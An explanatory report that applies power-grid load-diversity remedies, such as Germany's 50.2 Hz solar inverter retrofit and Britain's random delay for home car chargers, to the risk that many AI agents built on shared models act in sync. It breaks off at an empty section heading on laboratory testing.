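# Load-diversity remedies from power grids applied to populations of AI agents

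## Load diversity in electricity and the question it raises for AI agents

Load diversity is the tendency of electricity users to reach their highest demand at different times, so that the peak of the whole group is smaller than the sum of the individual peaks. One household runs its oven while the neighbours are still driving home, and one heat pump switches off as the one next door switches on, so the transformer serving the street carries only the load of the appliances running at that moment. Engineers size cables and transformers for this combined load, which is why a grid can serve customers whose individual peaks add up to several times what it could deliver at once.

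Relying on load diversity fails when too many devices draw power at the same time, and engineers have remedies for this. A similar problem may be forming among AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, acts through software tools and reacts to the results. Many agents run on a few shared models, so if thousands of them receive the same price, alert or news item, they may respond together, much as identically programmed car chargers do. The grid's remedies are an obvious place to look for help, but they may not work because an agent decides what to do as well as when to do it.

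### Two measures of diversity

The standard measure of load diversity is the *coincidence factor*. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines it as the highest simultaneous demand of a group of consumers or appliances within some period, divided by the sum of their individual highest demands within the same period (*coincidence factor*, 1973). The *diversity factor* is the reciprocal (Electropedia, 1973). Suppose 100 homes each peak at 8 kW, for a total of 800 kW, but never draw more than 200 kW together. Their coincidence factor is 200/800, or 0.25, and their diversity factor is 4. If they all peaked at the same moment, both factors would be 1 and the street would need 800 kW of capacity, four times as much.

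Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, simulated 100 German single-family homes hour by hour for a year. Their individual hourly peaks averaged 7.2 kW, or 720 kW in total, but the group's demand peaked at 169 kW, at 7 p.m. one day in February. The coincidence factor, which is the group's peak divided by the sum of the individual peaks, was therefore about 0.23. Electric cars give a similar result. In *ev-flow* (2026), a generator of synthetic charging data for the United States, 1,000 cars that charge as soon as their owners plug them in have a joint peak of about a quarter of the sum of their individual peaks.

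A note to Electropedia's definition requires anyone using the term to specify the level of the system, because diversity grows with the size of the group. *Aggregate Peak EV Charging Demand* (2024) simulated random groups of 1 to 1,024 charging points, and the peak per point fell steeply as small groups grew. A factor that holds for a town can therefore be badly wrong for a single street. The equivalent for agents is to specify which market or service they all act on.

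### How a shared signal destroys diversity

A coincidence factor of 0.25 depends on people and machines using power at different times, and a common clock is enough to synchronise them. In several trials by utilities that offered cheaper electricity at fixed night hours, many car owners set their vehicles to start charging at the minute the cheap period began. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) calls this pattern a "timer peak". Home batteries can produce the same pattern. Hirth's review of earlier work includes a randomised British trial with 708 installations, on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The households' demand on the grid came to peak at 2 a.m., about 40% above their old evening peak.

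A shared threshold has the same effect, as with the German solar inverters that were all set to disconnect when grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz.

Devices that respond separately to the same price can create a higher peak than devices that all start at a set time. Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, simulated a rural German network of 99 connections behind one transformer, with an electric car at 30% of the connections and a heat pump at 30%. In every run of the winter week, the cars made the same trips and drew the same energy, but at different times. When all cars started at 18:00, or on arrival if they came home later, the transformer peaked at 138% of its rating. When each car had its own random start time around 18:00, the peak was 79%. When each car and heat pump minimised its own bill against the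 same electricity price, the peak was 253%, and the voltage at the far end of the line fell below the permitted band, even though the devices exchanged no information. About thirty chargers of 11 kW and thirty heat pumps of 8 kW total 570 kW, or 228% of the transformer's 250 kVA, so the flexible devices had lost nearly all their load diversity and were drawing close to their combined maximum, on top of ordinary household use.

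Adding another shared signal did not help. When Hein and colleagues added a grid fee to the price, with a discount between midnight and 6 a.m., the weekly peak occurred during the discount hours in 99 of 104 weeks, compared with 53 without the fee. The peak was still at least 89.8% as high as without the fee.

There is a serious objection to results of this kind. Hein and colleagues assumed that the fleet did not affect the electricity price, and they deliberately made the heat pumps identical as a stress case. In a real market, a large fleet charging in the cheapest hour raises the price in that hour, which shifts some charging to other hours. Hirth found that if half of households own a battery, the combined peak rises by 83% with fixed prices but falls by 6% when prices respond to the batteries. For electric cars, responsive prices only reduced the increase from 324% to 24%. They can also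 fail where batteries cluster in a few neighbourhoods, because one neighbourhood barely affects a national price. How often drivers charge matters too. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) lists a Danish study in which all home charging waited until midnight, yet the combined peak rose by less than 32%, about the same as with uncontrolled charging, as long as drivers did not charge every day.

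So a shared signal does the most damage when nearly every device responds to it and the signal does not adjust to their combined demand. Prices adjust to some extent, but clocks and fixed thresholds do not.

Engineers have five remedies for devices that act in step:

- A random delay makes each device wait for a freshly drawn time before it acts.
- A per-unit offset gives each device its own fixed start time or trigger point, which it keeps.
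- A ramp limit caps how fast a device or fleet may change its output or demand.
- A limit on vendor share keeps any one maker's product, with its one set of settings, below a stated part of the fleet.
- A staggered signal reaches different groups of devices at different times or with different contents.

The random start times in Hein and colleagues' simulation were per-unit offsets, because each car drew one time and reused it all week. Financial markets also use circuit breakers, rules that automatically slow or halt trading when some measure crosses a set threshold. Circuit breakers give people time to react but don't make traders differ from one another.

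### Agents, instances and shared inputs

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, describes an agent as a language model plus surrounding software that runs a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. Each running copy is an instance with its own context, and one specification can produce any number of instances. An agent population is all the agents, whoever owns them, that act on the same market, service or resource. For example, an airline's booking system may handle requests from agents belonging to thousands of households and travel firms that are unaware of each other.

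The provider is the company that trains and serves the model, and the deployer is the person or firm that puts an agent to work. These terms are close to those in the EU's AI Act, though usage varies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firms in the middle of the chain, which adapt a model for a particular purpose, and "user" for the party that the Act treats as the deployer.

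A shared input is a message, report or identifier that several agents receive in identical form. It corresponds to the common clock or price on the grid.

Many agents will probably respond alike to a shared input. Nearly all of the 30 widely used agent products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, though the index leaves out smaller products, which may be more varied. Switching providers adds only limited variety, because models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. On one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) offers three possible explanations: overlapping training data from the public internet, similar training on human feedback, and similar architecture.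 Nobody has yet shown how much each contributes. Deployers can make their agents more alike by giving them the same prompt. Even telling agents to choose at random may not help if they see the same material, a problem examined in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026).

Some evidence suggests, however, that language models herd less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding test, first run on financial professionals, with language models. The models followed their own private signal 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the humans. Chains of copying appeared in 0–9% of the models' decisions and roughly 20% of the humans'.

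This is good news about imitation, but we can learn little from it about load diversity because the experiment gave each participant its own private signal. Agents that follow their own signals and ignore the crowd will still act alike if those signals are the same, as the chargers in the German simulation did without copying each other.

Whether agents synchronize can depend on both the model and how the group's state is described to it. In the simulations in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), populations of GPT agents synchronized when they received the state as a numerical summary, while Claude agents did so when they received it as a histogram and the coupling between agents was stronger. The two descriptions may have differed in how much information they carried, so it is unclear whether wording alone can switch a population between synchronized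 and unsynchronized behavior. Even so, a remedy that works for one model under one prompt may do nothing for another model or prompt.

### The same time and the same choice

A car charger's start time is almost the only thing about it that can be adjusted, so a delay is a nearly complete remedy. The comparison with agents begins to weaken here, because agents decide more than when to act.

Suppose 1,000 agents must each order from one of ten suppliers, and each supplier can fill 100 orders. If all the agents pick the same supplier, 900 orders fail. If they also each wait a random time of up to an hour, the supplier's website receives about 17 requests a minute instead of 1,000 at once, which it can probably handle, but 900 orders still fail. If each agent instead picks a supplier at random, independently of the others, each supplier receives about 100 orders, give or take ten, and only about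 40 of the 1,000 fail, even if all the orders arrive in the same second.

Acting at the same time and making the same choice are therefore separate problems, and either can occur without the other. Random delays, per-unit offsets and ramp limits address timing. A limit on vendor share addresses identical choices, because it changes which systems make the decisions. A staggered signal may address both problems if the groups receive different information, but only timing if they receive the same information later.

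A delay can affect agents' choices indirectly if the situation changes while they wait. Reid and colleagues describe a market with a few main sellers, such as energy retail, in which one seller's small price cut draws a large population of consumer agents at once. The seller raises its price to cope with the surge, the agents move to the next-cheapest seller, and that seller raises its price in turn. Hirth describes the same loop among identical batteries facing a posted price. They all move to whichever hour is slightly cheaper, retailers anticipate this, that hour becomes the most expensive, and charging flips back and forth. Differences among the batteries are one thing that can prevent this loop. A mandatory delay between decision and purchase, which Reid and colleagues list among the possible controls, slows such a loop and gives sellers and regulators time to respond, but it doesn't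 change why the agents all preferred the same seller.

### What a remedy has to show

Whether a grid remedy is worth applying to AI agents depends on whether it spreads out their actions, what drawbacks it has, who can impose it, and whether anyone can check compliance.

Spreading has to show up across the population, as a lower combined peak or a wider distribution of choices, because one agent's unpredictable behaviour doesn't show that a thousand agents will spread out. The burden falls on whoever waits or takes the second-best option, and that may be only the considerate. Reid and colleagues make this point about shared resources, where an organisation that tells its agents to hold back soon loses out to others that do not.

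Voluntary restraint is thus a weak foundation, and who can impose a rule matters a good deal. A marketplace operator sees the combined effect of all the agents that trade there, and Reid and colleagues therefore place transaction delays and circuit breakers at that level. The open internet may have no such operator. Reed and colleagues find that knowledge is also scattered along the supply chain. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while users may not know about those weaknesses.

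The biggest disadvantage of agents compared with devices is that they are harder to check. An inspector can put a charger on a bench, trigger it a hundred times and record when it starts. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt and what it has just read. The model itself may also change. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* cautions that the model in its own runs may have changed over time even though the identifier stayed the same. According to Reid and colleagues, no single deployer in an open environment can observe even how many agents in a population share a model.

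## Germany's 50.2 Hz inverter retrofit

In July 2012 the German government ordered grid operators to change the settings of several hundred thousand solar plants that were already running. The owners had followed the rules, but one rule made every plant disconnect from the grid at the same frequency, 50.2 Hz. Engineers have seldom had to restore load diversity to a fleet already in use. Providers and deployers would face the same task if they discovered only after deployment that their AI agents act in sync.

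### A safe rule for a single inverter

The European grid runs at 50 Hz. Its frequency rises when power stations produce more than consumers draw and falls when they produce less, so a device can read the balance of the whole system from its own connection. An inverter, which turns a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current, uses this reading to determine whether to stay connected. Michael Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, traces the 50.2 Hz limit to requirements of 2005 and 2006 that plants on the low-voltage network switch off immediately at that frequency. This made sense for a few units, since each plant that switched off removed a little of the excess generation. The certification company DNV accepts the rule as appropriate in itself in *The German 50.2 Hz problem*.

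By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity, roughly 70% of it on the low-voltage network. According to the economics ministry (BMWi) page *Grid-related ancillary services*, about 9 GW would have shut down abruptly if frequency had reached 50.2 Hz in sunny weather. The balancing reserve of the whole European grid could cover up to 3 GW. Döring gives a worst case of 14 GW, more than four times the reserve. He probably counts more plants, because the 9 GW in the 2011 press release *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant*, from the electrical engineers' association VDE, covers only low-voltage plants above 10 kW built since September 2005. Even losing 9 GW would have turned a 2 GW surplus into a 7 GW shortage almost at once.

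Döring, Beier and colleagues (2018), in *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen*, simulated the European grid with low demand, strong sunshine and a failed export cable that left 2 GW too much power in the system. When the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, nearly 6 GW of plants switched off. The frequency then fell below 49.8 Hz, where more plants disconnected. Twelve seconds after the cable failed, it fell past 49.5 Hz, the trigger point for a much larger group. By then, only cutting power to whole districts could have stopped the fall.

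However, they chose these conditions by hand. When they simulated the same fault in every hour of a year, using demand and weather from 2015 and the plants not yet retrofitted at the end of 2017, frequency passed 50.2 Hz in almost 400 hours, all at night, and at most 650 MW disconnected. The danger was therefore rare but real. VDE stated in 2011 that frequency had never reached 50.2 Hz in normal operation, while Döring points out that it did so in Germany during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European disturbance of 2006, when the country had little solar power to lose.

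Reconnection was also a risk. DNV describes a "yo-yo effect", in which all the inverters reconnect at the same moment once frequency returns to normal, push it back over the limit and disconnect again.

DNV notes that inspectors could not have found the problem by testing inverters one at a time, because each inverter did exactly what the rule required. It recommends also testing models of the whole system. Evaluating AI agents one at a time has the same limitation, since a response that is sensible from one agent may be harmful when 10,000 agents give it.

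### A gradual response, with assigned cut-offs as the fallback

Network operators and manufacturers changed the settings of new plants first, voluntarily from spring 2011 and under a binding standard from January 2012. For existing plants the government needed a law, the System Stability Ordinance. Its original text, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung zum Erlass der Systemstabilitätsverordnung und zur Änderung der Anreizregulierungsverordnung* (2012), sets out four options for low-voltage plants. Grid operators had to take them in order and could move to the next only if the current one would have meant replacing the inverter:

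1. Update the inverter to VDE's 2011 standard, under which it reduces its output gradually as frequency rises.
2. Set the similar but older curve from the 2008 guideline for medium-voltage plants.
3. Give the inverter a new fixed cut-off frequency, assigned so that the cut-offs of the whole fleet are spread out.
4. Leave the inverter as it is.

With a gradual curve, an inverter reduces its output steadily as the frequency rises from 50.2 Hz to 51.5 Hz. Döring and colleagues model the curve with a slope that works out to 40% of output per hertz, so a plant cuts 20% of its output at 50.7 Hz and about half just below 51.5 Hz. Every plant can follow the same curve at the same moment, because a small rise in frequency now causes a small reduction instead of a total loss.

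The third option produces a similar result from inverters that can only be on or off. Inverters that accept settings in steps of 0.1 Hz received one of eight cut-offs from 50.30 to 51.00 Hz, and those with finer settings received one of eight from 50.25 to 50.95 Hz. That makes sixteen cut-offs, 0.05 Hz apart. According to the slides of the *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), which prepared the programme, about 4 GW of the 9 GW could follow a curve, which leaves about 5 GW for assigned cut-offs. Spread evenly over sixteen values, 5 GW would disconnect in steps of about 310 MW, roughly a tenth of the European reserve. Each of these inverters had to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, and could reconnect only once frequency had fallen to its own cut-off.

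The ordinance requires cut-offs to be spread evenly by capacity, not by number of inverters, within each transmission operator's zone. In practice the operators assigned cut-offs by product. A distribution grid operator looked up each inverter by maker, type and, where necessary, serial number range, firmware version or year of manufacture, in a list that the transmission operators explain in *Wechselrichter-Liste für Verteilnetzbetreiber; 50,2 Hz Umrüstung* (2014). The list showed which option to use and any new cut-off, and the distribution operator then hired an installer to make the change. Two neighbours with the same inverter could therefore have the same cut-off, which is harmless as long as the spread holds across the zone.

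The known weakness of assigned cut-offs is that the ordinance did not define how quickly an inverter must react once frequency reaches its cut-off. Döring and colleagues consider the effect on a real disturbance unclear. There is little practical evidence for the gradual curve, but it is favourable. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports, citing the solar industry, that gradual reduction has already helped to stabilise frequency on some occasions. Since 2018, Europe has required new inverters to reduce output gradually.

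### Cost, delay and the number of plants

The ordinance applied to low-voltage plants above 10 kW that had started operating between September 2005 and the end of 2011, and to certain larger or older ones. Plants above 100 kW had until August 2013 to comply, those above 30 kW until May 2014, and the rest until December 2014. Small systems on family homes were exempt.

VDE estimated that the retrofit would cost EUR 65 to 175 million, or roughly EUR 200 to 550 for each of the 315,000 plants it expected to need the work, plus up to EUR 2 million to adapt the emergency generators that network operators use during repairs. Most of the work was updating software or changing a setting, but someone usually had to visit the site because remote access was common only in plants well above 100 kW.

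Electricity consumers paid for the retrofit, not plant owners. Distribution grid operators hired the installers and recovered half the cost through grid fees, as the ordinance allowed. According to ECOLEX's *System Stability Network Ordinance* (2012), the other half came from the surcharge on electricity bills that also financed the fixed tariffs for solar power. Owners had to supply details of their inverters and let the installers in, and Döring notes that those who refused could lose the solar tariff.

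Published counts of the plants seem to conflict because they measure different things. VDE's 315,000 was a 2011 forecast for low-voltage plants only. Once the ordinance was in force, Döring put the total at about 400,000, probably because its scope was wider and owners had continued to build plants until the end of 2011. The 200,000 from 2014 counts only finished plants, which pv magazine reported in August of that year were about half of some 400,000 affected. The similar figure of 193,717 is the number of inverters that operators had converted by the end of September 2013, according to *System Stability Regulation*, a page on the transmission operators' website. These belonged to only 14,330 plants, since large plants came first and contain many inverters. Döring and colleagues later gave a final scope of about 500,000 plants and 14.5 GW across all voltage levels.

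The delay was predictable. The 2011 study had expected installers to retrofit 8,500 to 11,000 plants a month. At that rate, 400,000 plants would take three to four years, but the ordinance allowed 29 months. The Renewable Energies Agency, which supplied pv magazine's figures, attributed the delay to the large number of parties involved: network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

The 50.2 Hz programme was complete by the end of 2018, yet Döring and colleagues estimated that low-voltage plants feeding in between 2.65 and 3.35 GW could still disconnect at a critical frequency. They could not tell whether Germany was above or below its European target of 3.16 GW because the settings of some plants were not reliably known. Only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofit programmes by then. France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for the old inverters to wear out,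 which takes 10 to 20 years.

### The same mistake at 49.5 Hz

While working on the solar plants, engineers found that many wind, biomass, small hydroelectric and combined heat and power plants disconnected when frequency fell to 49.5 Hz. This is worse than switching off at 50.2 Hz, because a falling frequency means the grid is already short of power. The ministry estimated that this affected 27 GW of capacity in about 21,000 plants, and the government extended the ordinance to them in 2015.

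The amended text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), forbids these plants to disconnect automatically between 47.5 and 50.2 Hz and spreads their upper cut-offs evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz. It is also stricter with owners, who had to arrange the work themselves, prove within twelve months that it was done, and pay the first EUR 7.50 per kW of capacity and a quarter of anything above that. Transmission operators must make spot checks, and owners who don't comply can be fined.

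Döring and colleagues simulated the sudden loss of a 3 GW power station in every hour of a year to test the effect of such repairs across Europe. With the plants as they were at the end of 2017, frequency fell below 49.0 Hz, the level at which grid operators start to cut off districts, in 341 hours. Repairing about 4 GW of the plants that disconnect at 49.5 Hz, as Germany, Switzerland and Portugal were doing or planning, made hardly any difference. Repairing another 3 GW that disconnect earlier, between 49.5 and 49.8 Hz, kept the frequency from falling below 49.0 Hz in any hour, because the loss of those plants had been lowering it to the point where the larger group disconnected. Adding 1 GW of reserve had the same effect without any repairs.

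Both results are relevant to agents. If agents in a population have triggers of varying sensitivity, the most sensitive ones may start the cascade, and correcting them first may help more than correcting a larger number of others. Extra capacity can also substitute for diversity, and it may well be cheaper for an overloaded website.

### What can be changed in an agent after release

Different parties control an agent's model, its prompt and the settings of its tools.

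A provider that hosts its own model can replace it on its servers without installers, and every agent that relies on the model may behave differently from the next request on. German grid operators needed years for a comparable correction. However, because a central update reaches all the agents at once, it can replace one shared behavior with another. Suppose that AI travel agents built on one model all book the first flight in a list, and the provider corrects this with a version that chooses departures around 9 a.m. The agents would then all switch to the same new flight overnight. Grid operators would have made the same mistake if they had moved every inverter from 50.2 to 50.5 Hz, which is why the ordinance requires the cutoff frequencies to be spread evenly.

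Providers often let deployers stay on a dated version of a model, which slows the change down. But retiring the old version on an announced day also synchronizes deployers, because everyone who has waited until then switches at the same time.

A provider can publish a better version of a model, but it cannot recall or alter weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them. Solar plants were easier to reach because each had a grid connection and a network operator that knew the address. France and Belgium chose to wait for old inverters to be replaced, an approach that may work better for models than for inverters. Although weights never wear out, their users have other reasons to move to newer models.

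Only deployers can change their agents' prompts and tool settings. If thousands of them have told their agents to sell when a price falls by 5%, the provider can't remove that threshold by updating the model. It can warn the deployers, but unlike the German inverter owners, they don't risk losing a tariff if they ignore the warning.

### Staged roll-outs

Software companies commonly release an update to a small share of users, watch for faults and then widen the release. A provider can do the same with a new model, for example by moving 1% of its accounts first, then 10%, then the rest. This works well for faults that appear in single instances but much less well for faults like the 50.2 Hz setting. One percent of 9 GW is 90 MW, which the grid's reserve would have absorbed without anyone noticing. The loss would have exceeded the 3 GW reserve only after a third of the fleet had the faulty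 setting. A provider that watches only for visible harm will see nothing wrong until the roll-out is well advanced. To catch the fault earlier, it would have to measure how similarly the agents in the first group act and work out what that similarity would do at full scale.

A staged rollout limits the damage from an unnoticed fault, because for some weeks two versions of the model are in use and only some of the agents have the new behavior. A provider could extend this period or keep two versions in service permanently, but it would then have to maintain both, and deployers would find it harder to predict what their agents will do. The benefit also depends on how the provider divides its customers. If it moves them region by region, all the agents in one local market may change on the same day. To prevent this, it would have to split the agents within each market, and it often doesn't know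 which market an agent is acting in.

Because the German programme was gradual, the transmission operators could also correct their own instructions. They warned that the option and cut-off for a given inverter might change during the programme, and told distribution grid operators to use the latest version of the list when planning the work and hiring installers.

Withdrawing an update needs the same care as releasing it, because a provider that returns all its customers to the old version at once risks a yo-yo effect. A staged return is safer, unless the fault is something like a security hole, where every hour of delay does harm.

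### Registers and graded triggers

The equivalent of the inverter list for AI agents would be a register of deployed models. It would have to record the provider, the model version, the deployer and how much business the agent does in a given market. The amount of business matters because the German operators spread cut-off frequencies by capacity, and one agent that buys for a supermarket chain may buy more than thousands that shop for households.

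Three things made the German list easier to compile than an AI register would be. First, the fleet was closed. The solar programme covered only plants built before 2012, so the operators could stop adding inverter types in January 2013, whereas agent populations change weekly. Second, the information was mostly in one place. For AI agents it is split between providers, which know which accounts use which model, and marketplaces, which know who places which orders, and neither can see the other's data. Third, an inverter has a type plate. Some SMA and Schüco devices displayed an internal code instead of the type, and the operators had to publish a conversion table, but model identifiers are even less dependable because they may stay the same when the model changes.

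Deployers can copy the gradual curve without any register. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold 100 units of an asset and have instructions to sell everything if the price falls by 5%. At that price, 100,000 units reach the market together. If each agent instead sells steadily as the fall goes from 5% to 15%, it has sold 10 units when the fall reaches 6%, and the population has sold 10,000, even if the agents are identical. Giving each agent a different threshold, spread evenly between 5% and 15%, produces the same total at 6%, because about 100 agents have sold everything and the rest have sold nothing. Different thresholds are the better choice when an action cannot be divided, such as accepting an offer or cancelling a booking.

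Individual thresholds are less fair than a gradual curve, though. An inverter set to 50.25 Hz always disconnects before one set to 51.00 Hz, but its owner hardly notices because the frequency very rarely gets that high. Agents may reach their triggers every day, and those with later thresholds always sell at a worse price. Deployers would have a reason to move their thresholds earlier, and if many did, the thresholds would bunch together again. The gradual curve avoids this because it treats everyone alike.

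This approach needs a signal that reflects the combined effect of all the agents. Grid frequency is such a signal because every reduction in output lowers it, and a market price is one to some extent. An agent trying to book through an overloaded website may not have one unless the website publishes its load.

### What made the retrofit possible

The German programme worked, though slowly, because grid operators knew where the plants were, the law required them to act, and the change was to a number that an installer could read and set. Public money also helped, because few owners would have paid several hundred euros to fix a problem that no single plant caused.

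AI deployment has some of the conditions behind the German retrofit. A provider that hosts a model knows its paying customers, much as a grid operator knows its connections, although it may not know the end users behind them. For downloaded weights there is usually no such record. The legal duty is largely missing, since outside financial trading no rule seems to oblige anyone to alter an agent because of what many similar agents do together. The German case suggests that a voluntary appeal would not be enough. It took a binding deadline and the threat of a lost tariff to reach even half the plants in two years.

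A threshold in ordinary program code around the model is as easy to inspect as an inverter's cut-off, and a deployer can change it in minutes. An inspector can only estimate a tendency in the model's weights, by running many instances on the same input. Deployers who want to be able to repair their agents later therefore have good reason to keep triggers and quantities in code rather than in the model. This is easiest to do before release, as Britain chose to do with its car chargers.

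## Britain's random delay for car chargers as a model for AI conformity rules

In 2021 the British government made load diversity a legal requirement for car chargers, before the country had installed most of them. Homes and workplaces had about 160,000 private charge points at the end of 2019, according to BEIS's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), the business ministry's impact assessment. The ministry wanted to avoid altering installed equipment later, as Germany had to. It already knew that in Electric Nation, a British trial of home charging, drivers who had chosen to delay charging caused a surge at 22:00 higher than the usual end-of-rush-hour peak. The surge stayed within the substation's limits, probably because other demand was low at that hour.

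A similar rule for AI agents would be a *conformity requirement*, a property that sellers must show a product has before they can sell it. The British rule is a useful model because it is short and cheap to meet, and because it leaves open some points that a rule for agents would have to settle.

### What regulation 11 requires

Regulation 11 of the UK Government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) requires chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start charging a car or raise or lower the charging rate. The charger picks the delay to the nearest second and draws a new one for each change, so the same households aren't always last, as they would be with a fixed offset. The rule applies to chargers sold for private use in Great Britain since 30 June 2022, at home or at work, but not to public or rapid ones.

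Every charger must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds (30 minutes), and its maximum delay must be adjustable over a communications network. The longer delay is there in case future regulation requires it, according to *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022), guidance from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which enforces the rules. The ministry chose a ten-minute default because some respondents to its consultation worried about inconvenience to drivers.

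The owner can cancel the delay on any occasion, unless that would endanger someone's health or safety. The delay also does not apply when the charger is providing "response" services, in which a third party controls it to help balance the grid and needs it to react immediately. OPSS does not intend to enforce the delay when a charger is drawing on the owner's solar panels or battery, or is slowing down to keep the building within its connection limit.

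A charger also skips the delay if something else, such as a smart meter, has already applied an equivalent one. This exception is worth copying for AI agents, because an agent's software, its model provider and the website it visits could easily each add a delay independently. Two independent waits of up to 600 seconds would double the average wait from five minutes to ten, but the steepest part of the combined ramp would be just as steep as with one wait, because so many pairs of waits add up to about ten minutes.

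### From a step to a ramp

If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW receive the same cheap-rate signal at midnight and start without a delay, demand jumps by 700 MW at once. If each charger instead waits a random time drawn uniformly from 0 to 600 seconds, demand climbs by about 70 MW a minute for ten minutes, which power stations can follow much more easily than a sudden jump. With the 1,800-second maximum, it would climb by about 23 MW a minute.

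The load still reaches 700 MW, because a car that needs three hours of charging has not finished when the last car starts. The delay therefore does not protect a street transformer that cannot carry all the chargers at once.

The result is different for short actions. If each device waits a uniformly random time of up to *W* and is then active for a time *d*, the coincidence factor is roughly *d/W* when *d* is shorter than *W*, and 1 when *d* is longer. If 100,000 agents each place an order that occupies a web server for two seconds, and the orders are spread over 600 seconds, the factor is about 0.003 and the server would need to handle around 333 orders at once, give or take a few dozen. A random delay should therefore work better for agents than for cars when the danger is an overloaded service.

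### Cost, paperwork and penalties

Manufacturers told BEIS that the delay was a relatively simple firmware feature, and the ministry estimated a one-time cost of £20,000 per manufacturer. If all of the 90 to 100 manufacturers had to add it, the industry would pay about £2 million, compared with a central estimate of £130 million for the regulations as a whole. Optional outside testing of the whole product would cost each manufacturer about £30,000.

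BEIS did not put a monetary value on the benefit because its model of the electricity system could not represent cars shifting their charging by a few minutes. The case for the delay rests on the arithmetic above and on surges like the one in Electric Nation.

The UK Government regulations require the seller to show that a charger complies. Every charger comes with a signed statement of compliance, and buyers can ask for a technical file that explains in plain English how the design meets each requirement. The file must record the software version at the time of sale and include any relevant test reports, but the law does not require a laboratory test. Sellers must also keep a ten-year register of the chargers they have sold.

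OPSS can order a seller to withdraw or recall non-compliant chargers and can fine the seller up to £10,000 for each one, about ten times what a home charger costs to buy and install. The maximum fine for obstruction or false statements is £250,000, according to OPSS's *Electric vehicle smart charge points regulations* (2024). Inspectors can also enter premises and seize products.

In practice OPSS has also been patient. A business can offer a written undertaking to comply, and OPSS's *Enforcement Undertaking Summary* for the manufacturer Compleo records an undertaking that OPSS accepted on the day the rules took effect. OPSS later moved its deadline from December 2022 to March 2024. Undertakings can concern any of the requirements, so this one doesn't show that the random delay was hard to build.

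### Writing the same rule for agents

A rule for shopping agents might require software outside the model to impose a random delay before an agent places, changes or cancels an order in response to a price feed. The software would draw each delay afresh from a uniform distribution between 0 and 300 seconds, and the customer could cancel the delay for a particular order. Each part of this rule involves a choice that was easier to make for chargers.

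A charger only has to delay changes in its load, but an agent may make 40 tool calls in one task. An average wait of five seconds before each call would add more than three minutes and do little to spread out the orders. The rule should therefore apply once per task and cover only actions that commit someone or use scarce shared capacity. These include retries after a failed request, since thousands of agents may receive the same error at the same moment. Software engineers already add small random waits, known as jitter, before retries.

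The charger rule applies to every change in load, whatever the cause, so a test laboratory can ignore the reason for a switch. A rule that delayed every order an AI agent places would be just as easy to check, but it would also slow down orders that no other agent is placing. A narrower rule would cover only responses to shared inputs, but an agent that receives a message usually cannot tell who else has received it. Some shared inputs are recognisable in advance, such as public price feeds, scheduled times and error codes, and a rule could list those.

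The UK Government's consultation document *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) proposes replacing the 2021 regulations with a set that also covers electric heating and home batteries. The trigger for the delay would be narrower, with appliances having to deliver a delay of up to ten minutes in aggregate "where there is a risk of herding". If rules for AI agents used that phrase, someone would have to decide when the risk exists.

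Regulation 11 requires a "random duration" of up to 600 seconds but does not specify its distribution. A manufacturer could arguably comply with a charger that waits less than ten seconds nine times out of ten. In the example above, 90,000 chargers would then start within ten seconds and add 630 MW. Nothing suggests that any manufacturer has done this, and they have little to gain because owners can cancel the delay. An agent developer who competes on speed would have a reason to favor short delays, so a rule for agents should specify a uniform distribution.

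The length of the window depends on the number of agents and the capacity of the service they use. If a million agents respond to the same price cut and the retailer can process 5,000 orders a second, the window must last at least 200 seconds, and 300 leaves a margin. Because the number of agents will change, a remotely adjustable maximum makes sense for agents too. But this setting is a new shared control, and anyone who breaks in and sets it to zero can synchronise the whole population. That is one reason to protect it as carefully as the agent's passwords.

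Ordinary software should choose the random delay, because a language model asked to pick one may pick the same one as its copies. Ordinary software can also produce identical delays, because it computes random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. A thousand agents launched from the same image with the same seed will all wait the same amount of time. Each instance therefore needs a private random number from a source that its copies do not share. The OPSS guidance lists the charger's random number generator among the components that manufacturers may need to protect against tampering.

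The charger exemptions translate fairly well to AI agents. A person waiting for an answer could cancel the delay, as a driver can. Actions inside the deployer's own systems could be exempt, like charging from one's own solar panels, because they use no shared capacity. Agents meant to react at once, such as those that block stolen payment cards, could be exempt as response services are. But only a person should be able to cancel a delay, and only for one order at a time, since an agent told to get the best deal would otherwise cancel every delay.

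### How a laboratory would test it

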